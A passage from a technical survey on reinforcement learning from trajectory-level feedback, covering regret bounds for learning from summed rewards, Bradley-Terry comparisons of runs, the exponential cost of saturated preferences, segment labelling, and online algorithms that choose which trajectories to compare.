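Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the half-folded state and nothing otherwise, and its policy gets there 80% of the time. The labels then average 0.8. A learner whose transition model wrongly puts the success rate at 50% would divide 0.8 by 0.5 and estimate the reward at 1.6, which is more than any step can earn. More episodes under the same wrong model would only increase its confidence in 1.6. A learner that uses the observed trajectories can correctly estimate the reward at 1 without a transition model, because the label is 1 whenever the robot reached the state and 0 whenever it didn't.

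Using a trajectory's actual counts instead of the policy's average counts also reduces the noise. With average counts, the noise includes chance differences between runs of the same policy, which can have a standard deviation as large as H/2. Actual counts leave only the randomness of the individual rewards, whose standard deviation is at most √H/2.

To learn efficiently from total rewards, the learner needs to see which states and actions produced them. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study a learner that sees only the total. Its regret can still grow like the square root of the amount of experience, but they prove that it must also depend exponentially on the horizon.

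A learner could also skip estimating per-step rewards and use policy gradients. These raise the probability of every action in a run in proportion to the run's total reward. Efroni and colleagues note that when good behaviour is hard to discover, the number of episodes this method needs can grow exponentially with H. They conjecture that exploration bonuses would fix this.

### A practical algorithm for unknown transitions

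Finding the policy with the highest score under the optimistic algorithm is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Dynamic programming, which finds the best policy by working backwards one step at a time, can't be used here because it needs per-step rewards. The uncertainty bonus does not split into per-step bonuses, since a step's contribution to a policy's uncertainty depends on the other steps in the run.

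Efroni and colleagues replace the bonus with random noise, an approach called Thompson sampling. Before each episode, the learner draws a random reward vector from a bell curve centred on r̂, with more spread in the directions where the ellipsoid is wide. It then computes the best policy for those rewards. Some draws will give a poorly explored action a high reward, and the learner will try it. Each draw is an ordinary list of per-step rewards, so dynamic programming works again. The regret bound rises by a factor of √(SA), to (SA)^(3/2) H√K with known transitions.

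With unknown transitions the learner also estimates the transition probabilities from the runs. It adds a bonus of about H/√n to the reward of any pair it has visited n times, since a mistake about where a step leads can affect the whole rest of the run. This bonus belongs to a single pair, so it causes no difficulty for dynamic programming. When SA is at least H, the regret is of order

S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K

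plus a term that does not grow with K, apart from logarithms, and stops mattering after about SAH episodes. The label noise is the same as before, and rewards and transitions still don't vary by step.

In the small task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this bound falls below the trivial loss of HK only after about S⁴A³H = 800,000 episodes. The guarantee is therefore weak for tasks of modest size, although the algorithm may learn sooner, since its real regret can be far below the bound.

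The dependence on H is also worse than its exponent suggests. Efroni and colleagues give √(SAH²K) as the best rate for per-step feedback when transitions are the same at every step. Their own bound is larger by a factor of √H, and by a much larger factor in S and A. Du and colleagues remove the √H for unknown transitions as well, but their bound of S^(5/2)A²H√K has an extra factor of √(SA). It is therefore the better bound only when the horizon is longer than SA, and their algorithm is too slow for all but tiny tasks.

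### Matching the rate for per-step feedback

*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the regret to order √(SAH³K) for large K. Zhang and colleagues (2023) had proved the same rate for per-step feedback, with a matching lower bound that holds once K is at least SAH. That lower bound also applies to sum feedback, because totals contain less information than the individual rewards.

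The 2025 algorithm combines two new ingredients, the first of which is a tighter confidence region for the rewards, built with techniques from linear bandits. In the derivation of SAH√K, one factor of √(SA) comes from the radius β and another from the sum of the uncertainties. To end up with a single √(SA), an analysis of this type needs a region whose width in the relevant directions hardly grows with SA. The original ellipsoid is larger than necessary because it bounds errors in every direction, while the learner only needs accurate values for policies. Treating each policy as a separate option doesn't help much either. Efroni and colleagues considered bandit methods whose guarantees depend on the logarithm of the number of options, but with A^(SH) policies that logarithm is about SH, which leads to similar guarantees.

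The other component is a *reference transition model*, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) use to guide exploration. Counting actual visits is enough to interpret a run after it has happened, but the learner must also decide which policy to run next. To do that, it has to predict which pairs a policy will visit, and so how much the policy's total would reveal about the rewards. With a poor model of the transitions, the learner can choose runs that provide little information. A reference model makes these predictions more dependable.

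The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the number of episodes after which each bound falls below HK, with figures for S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10. In the rows for Efroni and Du, neither rewards nor transitions vary by step.

| Result | Feedback | Transitions | Regret | Episodes before the bound is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, optimistic | Sum | Known | SAH√K | (SA)² = 400 |
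| Du and colleagues | Sum | Known | SA√(HK) | z²H⁴ = 10,000 if z = 1 |
| Efroni and colleagues, sampling | Sum | Unknown | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K | S⁴A³H = 800,000 |
| Du and colleagues | Sum | Unknown | S^(5/2)A²H√K | S⁵A⁴ = 1,600,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Sum | Unknown | √(SAH³K) | Rate holds only for large K |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Per-step | Unknown, vary by step | √(SAH³K) | SAH = 200 |

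The 2025 rate corresponds to a sample complexity of SAH³/ε² episodes, compared with S⁴A³H³/ε² for the sampling algorithm. At high enough accuracy, this reduces the number of episodes by a factor of S³A², which is 4,000 in the small task.

One number per run can be as good as H numbers, partly because the learner is judged on returns. To estimate a run's return from per-step feedback, the learner has to add up H noisy rewards, and their errors add up to the same √H as the error in a single total. The learner also learns the transitions equally fast with either type of feedback, because it sees every state in both cases. When transitions vary by step, learning them accounts for much of the H³.

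That last point limits what we can conclude from the match in rates. When transitions stay the same at every step, the rate with per-step feedback is √(SAH²K), so a sum-feedback bound of √(SAH³K) would still be worse by a factor of √H. The match also depends on the noise. A person's overall score for a long run might be far less precise than a sum of H careful scores, and in Ren and Xie's offline setting, which allows labels that noisy, using totals adds a factor of H.

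The 2025 bound is also only asymptotic. It has the stated form only once K is large enough for its other terms to be negligible, so the rate alone doesn't determine how many episodes a given task needs. Several earlier algorithms for per-step feedback had the same limitation, reaching the best possible rate only after what Zhang and colleagues (2023) call an "enormous burn-in cost". Their algorithm removes this burn-in, but the guarantee for sum feedback is still only asymptotic.

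Even so, the result answers Efroni and colleagues' open question of whether SA√(HK), the rate suggested by general linear bandit theory, was the best possible for known transitions, given that visit counts are much more structured than arbitrary features. The 2025 rate is lower whenever SA exceeds H², and knowing the transitions can only make the task easier, so the structure does help for large K. How much it helps is less clear, since Du and colleagues' lower bound for known transitions is only √(SAHK).

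With known transitions and rewards drawn from a fixed distribution, *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) achieves regret that grows only logarithmically over time. If an adversary can instead change the rewards between episodes, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves that the best possible rate with known transitions is H²√(SAK).

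### Tasks with too many states to count

The bounds so far don't help with a robot that has a camera, which may never see the same state twice. Theoretical work usually handles this by assuming a *linear Markov decision process*, where d known features describe each state-action pair and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The regression barely changes, since the learner can add up features along a trajectory instead of counting visits to each state-action pair.

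Exploration is harder. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, point out that treating the problem as a linear bandit would make the regret bound depend on the number of states again. They let rewards and transitions vary by step, so they estimate dH reward coefficients from the totals by regularised least squares. Their algorithm then draws several random perturbations of the estimate, computes a policy for each and runs the policy with the highest predicted value. A single draw is only sometimes optimistic, but with roughly log K draws, at least one is almost certain to be optimistic. Using several draws makes the proof simpler than for Thompson sampling with one draw.

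Their regret is of order √(d⁵H⁷K) when the transitions are unknown and the label is again a sum of H rewards between 0 and 1. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it falls below HK only after about d⁵H⁵ episodes, which is ten billion for 10 features and 10 steps.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the bound for unknown transitions by a factor of H^(3/2), to order d^(5/2)H²√K, for rewards of fixed size that don't vary by step. For known transitions, they prove an upper bound of d√(HK) and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithms. With general features, the rate therefore can't be improved further in the way that visit counts allow. The faster rate for large K relies on the extra structure of the tabular special case, where d = SA and each state-action pair has its own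 feature.

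## How much one comparison reveals, and the effect of shorter segments

A comparison of two runs gives the learner less information than a score for each run would, and how much less depends on how far apart the two returns are. Near a tie, a small change in the returns visibly changes how often the judge prefers each run. As the gap grows, the logistic curve flattens, so the same change has less effect.

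### From least squares to logistic regression

Least squares suits labels that average out to the return. The average of a yes-or-no answer is the choice probability, which follows an S-shaped curve, so theorists usually switch to *maximum likelihood*, which picks the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. For runs A and B whose count vectors differ by z, the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer A is p = 1/[1 + exp(−γ z · r)]. Let y be 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 otherwise. The learner then chooses r to maximise

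Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] − (λ/2)|r|²

The last term penalizes large rewards, as in the regression on totals. No formula gives the solution directly, but the expression has a single peak, so a computer can find it iteratively.

In the two-step example with actions L and R, suppose RL beats LL in 65 of 100 comparisons. Without the penalty, the best-fit estimate of the gain from playing R at step one is 0.62, close to the true 0.6. If RL had won all 100 comparisons, a larger estimate would always make the results more probable, so the estimate would grow without bound. The penalty keeps it finite, but its value then depends mostly on λ.

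### The information in one answer

*Fisher information* measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the rewards move away from their true values. Differentiating the log-likelihood of one answer with respect to r gives γ(y − p)z. Differentiating again gives −γ²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, and the information is the same expression with the sign reversed:

information in one answer = γ² p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The matrix zzᵀ means the answer carries information only about z · r, the gap between the two returns. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve at that gap. It is 0.25 at a tie and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain.

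The formula combines the signal in a comparison with its noise. If the gap grows by a small amount δ, the choice probability changes by γp(1 − p)δ, which is the signal. The noise is the standard deviation of the binary answer, √[p(1 − p)]. The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore γ²p(1 − p)δ². This ratio is smaller for lopsided comparisons, where p is near 0 or 1, because their signal shrinks faster than their noise.

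Adding up the information from all the comparisons gives the counterpart of the matrix M from the regression on totals:

λI + Σᵢ γ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Every comparison now has its own weight, which depends on the rewards the learner is trying to find. Du et al. and Liu et al., who study yes-or-no labels for parts of a run, avoid this dependence by assuming the smallest slope that the limits on the rewards allow. This is safe but pessimistic, because it treats every label as if it were the least informative possible.

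If the judge compares the same pair n times, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√[nγ²p(1 − p)]. Setting this to 0.1, with γ = 1, gives the last column of this table:

| Gap in return | Chance that the better run wins | Slope p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

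At these numbers a change of 0.1 in the gap is one standard error. Detecting it reliably takes about four times as many.

Counting upsets, the comparisons that the worse run wins, helps explain the large numbers. At a gap of 10, an upset happens about once in 22,000 comparisons. At a gap of 10.1, it happens once in 24,300, about 10% less often. Measuring the upset rate to within 10% takes roughly 100 upsets, which at a gap of 10 means 2.2 million comparisons. A learner that makes only a thousand comparisons will probably see no upsets, and can then conclude only that the gap is likely to be above 5.8.

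This matters when the learner has to combine gaps. In the two-step example without RL, the learner found the gain at step one by subtracting one gap from another. A policy's value is also an average over good and bad runs, so estimating it requires knowing how much better the good ones are. If the learner only has to identify the better of two runs, ten identical answers are enough.

### The judge's sensitivity

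The sensitivity γ affects the information in two ways. A larger γ makes the choice probability respond more strongly to the gap, which multiplies the information by γ². It also pushes the probability towards 0 or 1 sooner. The next table gives the number of comparisons that bring the standard error of the gap down to 0.1 for three judges:

| Judge | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
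| γ = 0.1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 43,000 | 51,000 |
| γ = 1 | 400 | 510 | 15,000 | 2.2 million |
| γ = 3 | 44 | 250 | 36 million | 120 trillion |

The sensitive judge is by far the most informative when the two runs are nearly tied, but it is useless when the gap between them is large. The insensitive judge gives little information, and almost the same amount at every gap. For a given gap, the most informative judge has γ times the gap equal to about 2.4, and it picks the worse run about 8% of the time.

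In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the noise scale β corresponds to 1/γ, and a lower bound for a limited number of comparisons depends on β divided by the spread of the true rewards. As with converting between reward scales, you can't interpret a value of γ without knowing how far apart the returns are.

Some theoretical results avoid saturation by making the judge less sensitive as runs get longer. On the unit-step scale two returns differ by at most H, so with γ = 1/H the product of γ and the gap never exceeds 1, and the slope never falls below 0.197. However, the smaller γ makes each answer a noisier measure of the gap. Near a tie, the learner can estimate the gap from one answer as 4(y − ½)/γ, which has a standard deviation of 2/γ = 2H. At H = 100, the gap is at most 100, but the estimate from each answer has a standard deviation of about 200.

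The noisiest numerical scores that Ren and Xie allow have a standard deviation of H/2, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.71H. A comparison with γ = 1/H is about 2.8 times as noisy as that difference, so the learner needs roughly eight times as many comparisons as pairs of scores. This factor is constant, so the number needed grows with the same power of H in both cases. Whether a real judge's sensitivity falls as 1/H is an empirical question. A person who can easily see a difference of one unit in a short run may or may not notice it in a run ten times as long.

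### A factor exponential in the range of returns

If γ stays fixed while runs get longer, the slope at the largest possible gap shrinks exponentially. With γ = 1 and H = 20, returns on the unit-step scale can differ by 20, and the slope at that gap is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹.

This number enters the guarantees through one step in the proofs, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, set out clearly. From the answers, a learner can directly estimate choice probabilities, and standard statistics bounds the error. The learner's aim is a high return, though, so the proof has to convert an error in probability into an error in return:

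error in return ≈ error in choice probability / slope

If a proof makes no assumptions about the gaps in return between compared trajectories, it has to use the smallest slope of the logistic function. With γ = 1 and returns in a range of width R_max, this multiplies the error bound for returns by about exp(R_max), and so multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy by about exp(2R_max).

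The offline guarantee of Jia and colleagues contains such a factor. They fit rewards by maximum likelihood to pairs of runs from one fixed policy, with returns between 0 and V_max and γ = 1. Their bound on the error in the gap between two policies is proportional to

H^(3/2) V_max exp(2V_max) / √n

for n comparisons, with further factors for coverage and for the size of the class of candidates. They prove a bound of the same form for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Solving for n gives a factor of exp(4V_max). If V_max is 1, this is a constant of about 55. If returns can reach 20, it is more than 10³⁴, and the guarantee is empty.

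The information formula suggests a smaller factor than the exp(4V_max) in published bounds. At the worst possible gap, one answer carries about exp(−V_max) units of information, which suggests that the number of comparisons needed scales with exp(V_max). At V_max = 5, exp(V_max) is about 150, while exp(4V_max) is about 490 million. Part of the exponential factor in published bounds therefore comes from how they are proved.

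The exponential factor is less visible in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures regret in choice probability, meaning how much less often the learner's output beats an opponent than the best output would, so it doesn't need to convert to returns. But the algorithm still uses the uncertainty of each reward gap. In theory, the width of that uncertainty is proportional to the inverse of the smallest slope, and this inverse can be as large as 4 exp(S), where S is the largest gap allowed. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the width from past data instead, so the exponential factor doesn't enter the algorithm they run.

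A learner can also have small regret in choice probability while losing a lot of return. Against an opponent with a return of 0, a run with a return of 10 wins 99.995% of the time and a run with a return of 9 wins 99.988% of the time. A learner that always produces the second run instead of the first loses 1.0 in return per round, but less than 0.0001 in choice probability.

### Whether a learner can avoid it

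Jia and colleagues write that the exponential dependence is "a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model" and not an artefact of their analysis. They support this by citing five earlier papers whose upper bounds contain a similar factor. Those bounds show that the usual proof technique produces the factor, but not that it is unavoidable for every learner. Xie and others had conjectured in 2024 that it might be unavoidable even for a learner that chooses what to compare.

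Chen and colleagues disprove that conjecture under certain assumptions. Their idea is that the learner should look for a stronger opponent, because comparisons with a weak one take far more answers. For example, telling apart the runs worth 9 and 10 by comparing each with an opponent worth 0 takes about 110,000 answers per run. Comparing them directly takes about 20, because the judge then picks the better one 73% of the time.

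The SE-POPO algorithm starts without a strong opponent, so it builds one over about R_max stages. The opponent stays fixed within each stage. The learner repeatedly generates one response from its current policy and one from the opponent, receives a judgment of which is better, and updates the policy with a bonus for responses that might beat the opponent more often. The resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next stage.

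This works because of two facts about the logistic curve. First, if the opponent is far below the best response, the best response beats it almost always. A policy that wins nearly as often must then be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount, so each stage makes solid progress. Second, once the opponent is good enough, converting differences in win probability to differences in return requires a much smaller multiplier. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 better than the opponent, its shortfall from the best response is at most 20R_max times the difference in their chances of beating that opponent. This multiplier grows linearly with the range, whereas the usual one grows exponentially.

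Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total is about dR_max⁷/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while the exp(2R_max) factor in the usual conversion is only about 22,000. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million and exp(2R_max) is about 490 million. Constants aside, the new bound therefore improves on the usual conversion only when R_max is above about 7.

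The disagreement with Jia and colleagues is mostly about assumptions, and three of them matter:

- **Who picks the pairs.** Jia and colleagues work with a dataset that already exists. Chen and colleagues let the learner generate new responses and have them judged at every stage.
- **How choice probabilities behave.** Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the choice probability itself is a weighted sum of d known features of the two responses. A Bradley-Terry judge with d reward features generally breaks this assumption, because the logistic curve bends. They extend the result to a general measure of complexity, but that measure then has to be small for the task at hand.
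- **How many steps a run has.** They treat a language model's whole response as a single action, and leave responses built token by token, as well as conversations with several turns, to future work.

The last assumption is the biggest obstacle to applying the result to trajectories. Improving the opponent makes the comparison fair on average, but the two runs in any one pair can still differ widely by chance.

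A fixed dataset can also work if it contains close pairs between good runs. Suppose a policy produces a run worth 10 once in a hundred attempts, a run worth 9 equally often, and a run worth 0 otherwise. Among a million random pairs, about 20,000 compare the run worth 10 with a run worth 0, and the run worth 0 probably wins at most two or three of those. About 200 pairs compare the runs worth 10 and 9 directly, which is enough to show which is better. Choosing pairs online is one way to get such close pairs, and a large enough dataset may contain them by chance. The exponential factor is unavoidable only when they are missing.

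Chen and colleagues' experiments support the point about weak opponents. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model, the first on comparisons between two responses from the current model and the second on comparisons between the current model's responses and those of the weaker original. After the second round, both versions beat the original about 87% of the time, but the first had a higher average score from the reward model used as judge (−3.35, against −4.09 for the second). The second version's scores then changed little in the third round, as you'd expect if it was already winning nearly every comparison.

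SE-POPO's gains were modest. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method. The exponential factor may not dominate in three rounds on one model, so these results provide little evidence of how much the better guarantee helps in practice.

### Labelling parts of a run

A developer can also shrink the gaps by showing the judge less of each run. Du and colleagues divide every episode into m equal segments and label each one separately. In the *binary* version, the judge gives a segment a thumbs-up with probability 1/[1 + exp(−R)], where R is the segment's total reward. In the *sum* version, the learner sees R with noise. Per-step rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, so R lies between −Hr_max/m and Hr_max/m.

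For binary labels and known transitions, the regret of their algorithm grows with √K and has the factor

exp(Hr_max/2m)

along with polynomial factors. When the transitions are unknown, learning them adds a polynomial term and the exponential factor stays. Du and colleagues also prove that for large enough K every algorithm has regret of at least order exp[(½ − c)Hr_max/m] √(SAmK) on some task, where c can be any constant between 0 and ½. The exponents nearly match. For tasks with d linear features and r_max of at least ½, Liu and colleagues remove c altogether, with a lower bound of order exp(Hr_max/2m) d√(Km).

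In the task behind Du and colleagues' lower bound, one action leads to a state where every step earns r_max, and the others lead to a state where every step earns slightly less. If H = 20, r_max = 1 and the difference is 5%, the two kinds of run return 20 and 19. With one label per run, the judge gives a thumbs-down to the better run once in 490 million tries and to the worse run once in 180 million, so the learner will see only thumbs-up. If each run is split into ten segments, each segment returns 2 in the better run and 1.9 in the worse one, and the judge gives a thumbs-down 11.9% and 13.0% of the time, respectively. The learner can detect that small difference with a few thousand labels.

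More segments also mean more labels, and a label on a short segment has its own cost. A yes-or-no answer is about equally noisy however short the segment is, while the signal shrinks with the segment's length. This is where the √m in the lower bounds comes from. Reading the lower bound of Liu and colleagues as a sample complexity, the number of episodes grows like m exp(Hr_max/m) and the number of labels like m² exp(Hr_max/m). For H = 20 and r_max = 1, leaving out all other factors:

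| Segments m | Steps per segment | exp(Hr_max/2m) | Episodes, relative scale | Labels, relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,000 | 490 million | 490 million |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 44,000 | 88,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 590 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.4 | 270 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 74 | 740 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 54 | 1,100 |

Splitting a run in two makes the biggest difference. The learner should label every step if episodes are scarcer than the judge's time. When the judge's time is more limited, ten segments are better than twenty, because single steps give weak signals. With ten segments, the largest possible total is 2, close to the 2.4 at which an answer is most informative. These figures describe the worst case, where every segment's total is near its maximum. Long segments do much less harm when most segments have totals near zero.

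For sum labels, by contrast, the bounds that Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues prove for whole-run totals hold for any number of segments m, up to logarithmic factors, when the transitions are known. As with per-step rewards, the errors in the separate labels add up to the error in a single total. Du and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ, so m could still have some effect, but Liu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for general linear features match.

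This result depends on noise building up step by step. If the error in a judge's overall score were proportional to the segment's length, splitting the run into m segments and adding their scores would reduce the total error by a factor of √m. If the error were the same at every length, splitting would increase the total error by a factor of √m.

### Unequal segments and experiments

Liu and colleagues also let the learner cut up each run as it likes, after seeing the run and before seeing the labels. In their regret bound, a segment of length ℓ contributes a cost of

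exp(ℓr_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓr_max)

which is the inverse of the slope at the segment's largest possible total. The regret grows with the square root of the summed costs. For 20 steps, four segments and r_max = 1, equal segments of five steps cost about 600 in total. Lengths of 4, 4, 6 and 6 cost about 920. Lengths of 2, 2, 2 and 14 cost 1.2 million, nearly all of it from the long segment. Equal lengths are therefore the best choice for a fixed number of segments.

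Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion holds for this bound but may not hold for the problem itself. Their algorithm weights each label only by the segment's length, but a long segment whose total reward is near zero is highly informative. A learner with a rough idea of the rewards could cut runs into segments where good and bad stretches offset each other. Nobody has shown whether that would help overall.

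In simulations with H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, Du and colleagues varied m from 1 to 100. With binary labels, regret after 30,000 episodes fell as m grew, most steeply between m = 1 and m = 20. The factor exp(Hr_max/2m) falls from 72 billion to 3.5 between those values. The measured regret can't fall nearly that much, because no learner can lose more than 100 per episode in this task. With sum labels, in a smaller task, regret stayed almost flat and fell slightly for large m.

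Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with H = 24, 30 states, 6 actions and m from 1 to 24. Binary-label regret again fell substantially as m grew, sum-label regret changed only mildly, and equal segments did better than unequal ones. This is a weak test of an exponential law because r_max was 0.1, so a whole run's total could not exceed 2.4 and exp(Hr_max/2m) varied only between 1.05 and 3.3. Some of the improvement may also come from the algorithm, which adds more random exploration when segments are longer because it assumes the worst possible slope.

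### From thumbs-up labels to comparisons

A thumbs-up label rates one segment by itself, so these results don't automatically apply to comparisons. In the formula, however, a thumbs-up is the same as a win against a run worth exactly zero. Du and colleagues' lower bound therefore applies to any learner that compares every run with a fixed reference known to be worth zero, which means that always comparing against the same weak run can require exponentially many comparisons.

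It doesn't apply to a learner that can compare any two runs. In the hard task above, the learner could compare a run worth 20 with a run worth 19, and about 20 answers would be enough, whereas learning from single labels takes hundreds of millions of them.

Shorter segments still help in one respect, because they limit how much the two sides of a comparison can differ in total reward. On the unit-step scale, the limit for two clips of H/m steps is H/m. With H = 20, γ = 1 and ten clips per run, the difference is at most 2, so every answer provides at least 42% of the information that comparing two clips of equal total reward would. This bound requires no knowledge of the policies or of which runs are good, and it holds even when luck makes whole runs very unequal. Comparing clips can also determine part of the division of reward among steps that comparing whole runs leaves undetermined, because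 the potentials at the ends of two clips need not cancel.

When two whole runs are close to a tie, though, clips are inefficient. Estimating the gap between the runs from ten clip comparisons adds up ten errors, so matching the precision of whole-run comparisons takes about a hundred times as many answers. Short clips therefore make most sense early on, when the learner's runs vary widely in quality, and whole runs make more sense once its policies are close to each other. Single actions are the shortest clips, but comparing them works differently if the judge also considers what each action leads to. The calculation for clips also assumes that people judge a short clip by its summed reward, which they may not do.

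## Choosing trajectories to compare while learning

In online learning, the algorithm generates its own data. In each round it picks two policies, runs each for one episode, may ask the judge which trajectory was better, and updates its estimates. It has to choose the pairs carefully, because a comparison provides almost no information when one trajectory is clearly better, and a poor selection of pairs can leave the best policy undetermined.

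Most bounds for this setting contain a factor for how flat the judge's choice curve can get. κ (kappa) measures this flatness and equals one divided by the curve's smallest slope over all possible gaps in return. For a judge with γ = 1, κ is about 5 if returns can differ by at most 1, about 150 if they can differ by at most 5, and about 485 million if they can differ by at most 20. The bounds below leave out logarithmic factors and, unless stated otherwise, treat the sizes of the feature and weight vectors as constants.

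### Comparing two policies that could both be the best

Dueling RL, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, gives each trajectory d known features and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them. The features need not add up over steps. One could record whether the robot ever dropped the shirt, for example, in which case the best action may depend on what happened earlier. If the learner knows the transitions, each round goes as follows:

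1. Fit the weights to all answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every policy that no other policy beats by more than the remaining uncertainty.
3. Among these candidates, find the two policies whose difference in average features is the most uncertain.
4. Run both and ask the judge which run was better.

In the two-step example with actions L and R, all four runs start as candidates. The most informative pairs are RR against LL and RL against LR, because those runs differ at both steps. RL returns 1.0 more than LR, so a judge with γ = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and after enough answers the learner drops LR. When only RL is left, the learner compares RL with itself, so it learns nothing more but no longer loses any return.

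The regret bound follows much as it did for totals, but with differences between policies. With high probability, the best policy remains a candidate, and each round runs the pair of candidates whose difference is most uncertain. A round can therefore have high regret only if its comparison is also informative. The confidence region now has a radius of about κ√d, which gives regret of order κd√T over T rounds.

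This bound for known transitions doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, and it depends on H only through the size of the features. If the features are ordinary visit counts on the unit-step scale, d is SA, a count vector can have length H, and the reward vector can have length √(SA). The theorem then gives regret of order [κSA + H(SA)^(3/2)]√T.

With unknown transitions, the regret is of order

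κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)S√(AdT)

when returns have constant size, which corresponds to the unit-return scale. (The paper's abstract states different bounds from its theorems; these follow the theorems.) Getting within ε of the best policy then takes about (κ²d² + H⁴SAd + H³S²Ad)/ε² rounds, each with two episodes and one question. Only the κ²d² part comes from learning what the judge wants. The rest is the cost of learning the transitions, yet the judge has to answer a question in those rounds too.

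*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends this design to state spaces too large to list. The learner is given a class of possible preference functions and a class of possible transition models, and its regret depends on the *eluder dimension* of each. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at each input, two functions in the class can clearly disagree despite nearly agreeing on all the earlier ones. For functions linear in d features, it is about d. The learner fits the choice probabilities by least squares, keeps the policies that might be the best, and again runs the most uncertain pair.

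With d_P features for the transitions and d_T for the preferences, the regret over K episodes is of order d_P√(HK) + d_T√K. This regret measures lost win probability rather than lost return, so it is on neither of the usual scales. For a logistic judge, the eluder dimension also grows with the square of the ratio between the logistic curve's largest and smallest slopes, so the bound still depends on κ.

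The policy with the highest win rate also may not have the highest average return. Suppose a safe policy always returns 1, while a risky one returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The risky policy's average return is 2, but a judge with γ = 1 prefers its run to the safe policy's only about 42% of the time. A learner that minimises this kind of regret would settle on the safe policy.

Chen and colleagues (2022) also prove a lower bound on regret of order d_P√K + d_T√K. They start from a simpler problem in which each run gets a single yes or no. A learner built for comparisons can solve this problem by running two policies and treating a "yes" as preferred to a "no", with ties broken by a coin toss. If the two runs earn a "yes" with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first wins with probability ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2, which is a valid linear preference model. They then ignore the individual steps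 and treat each whole trajectory as one arm of a linear bandit. Every algorithm has regret of at least order d√K on some linear bandit, so the worst-case regret of learning from comparisons must be at least that large.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H in the transition term, which the authors suspect a finer analysis would remove. But we can learn little about credit assignment from the lower bound, because its learner faces bandit arms, which have no steps to divide the credit among, and H doesn't appear in the bound. The lower bound also relies on arbitrary trajectory features. Visit counts have more structure, which is why learning from totals can beat the general linear rate.

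### Turning comparisons into rewards

A learner can also convert the answers into numbers and pass them to an existing reward-based algorithm, using an interface built by Wang and colleagues. The interface runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a permanent reference. It maintains a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far.

When the base algorithm needs a label for a new trajectory τ, the interface checks how much the remaining reward functions differ in their predictions of R(τ) − R(τ₀). If the predictions are close, it returns one of them without querying the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times. The interface converts the win rate into a difference in return, returns that as the label, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

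Suppose the reference in the L and R example is LL. As calculated earlier, the judge's win rates give RL a label of about 0.6 and LR about −0.4. When the base algorithm then tries RR, every reward function that still fits the labels predicts about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the interface can supply this label without the judge. All labels are lower than the true returns by the same amount, R(LL), so the choice of policy isn't affected.

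If the base algorithm tolerates small label errors of size g, it needs the same number of episodes as it would with true rewards. A reward class of eluder dimension d can produce only about d trajectories on which the plausible rewards disagree. Each of these takes about κ²d/g² questions, so the total is about κ²d²/g².

This paper's best-known figures, for tables of states and actions, are H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² questions on the unit-step scale. They apply when the judge compares the immediate rewards of *single steps*, because the base algorithm in this result needs a reward at every step and comparisons of whole runs don't supply one. The questions can outnumber the episodes. For example, with 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10 and γ = 1, κ² is about 26 for single steps, and the formulas give roughly 20,000/ε² episodes and a million/ε² questions, ignoring constants.

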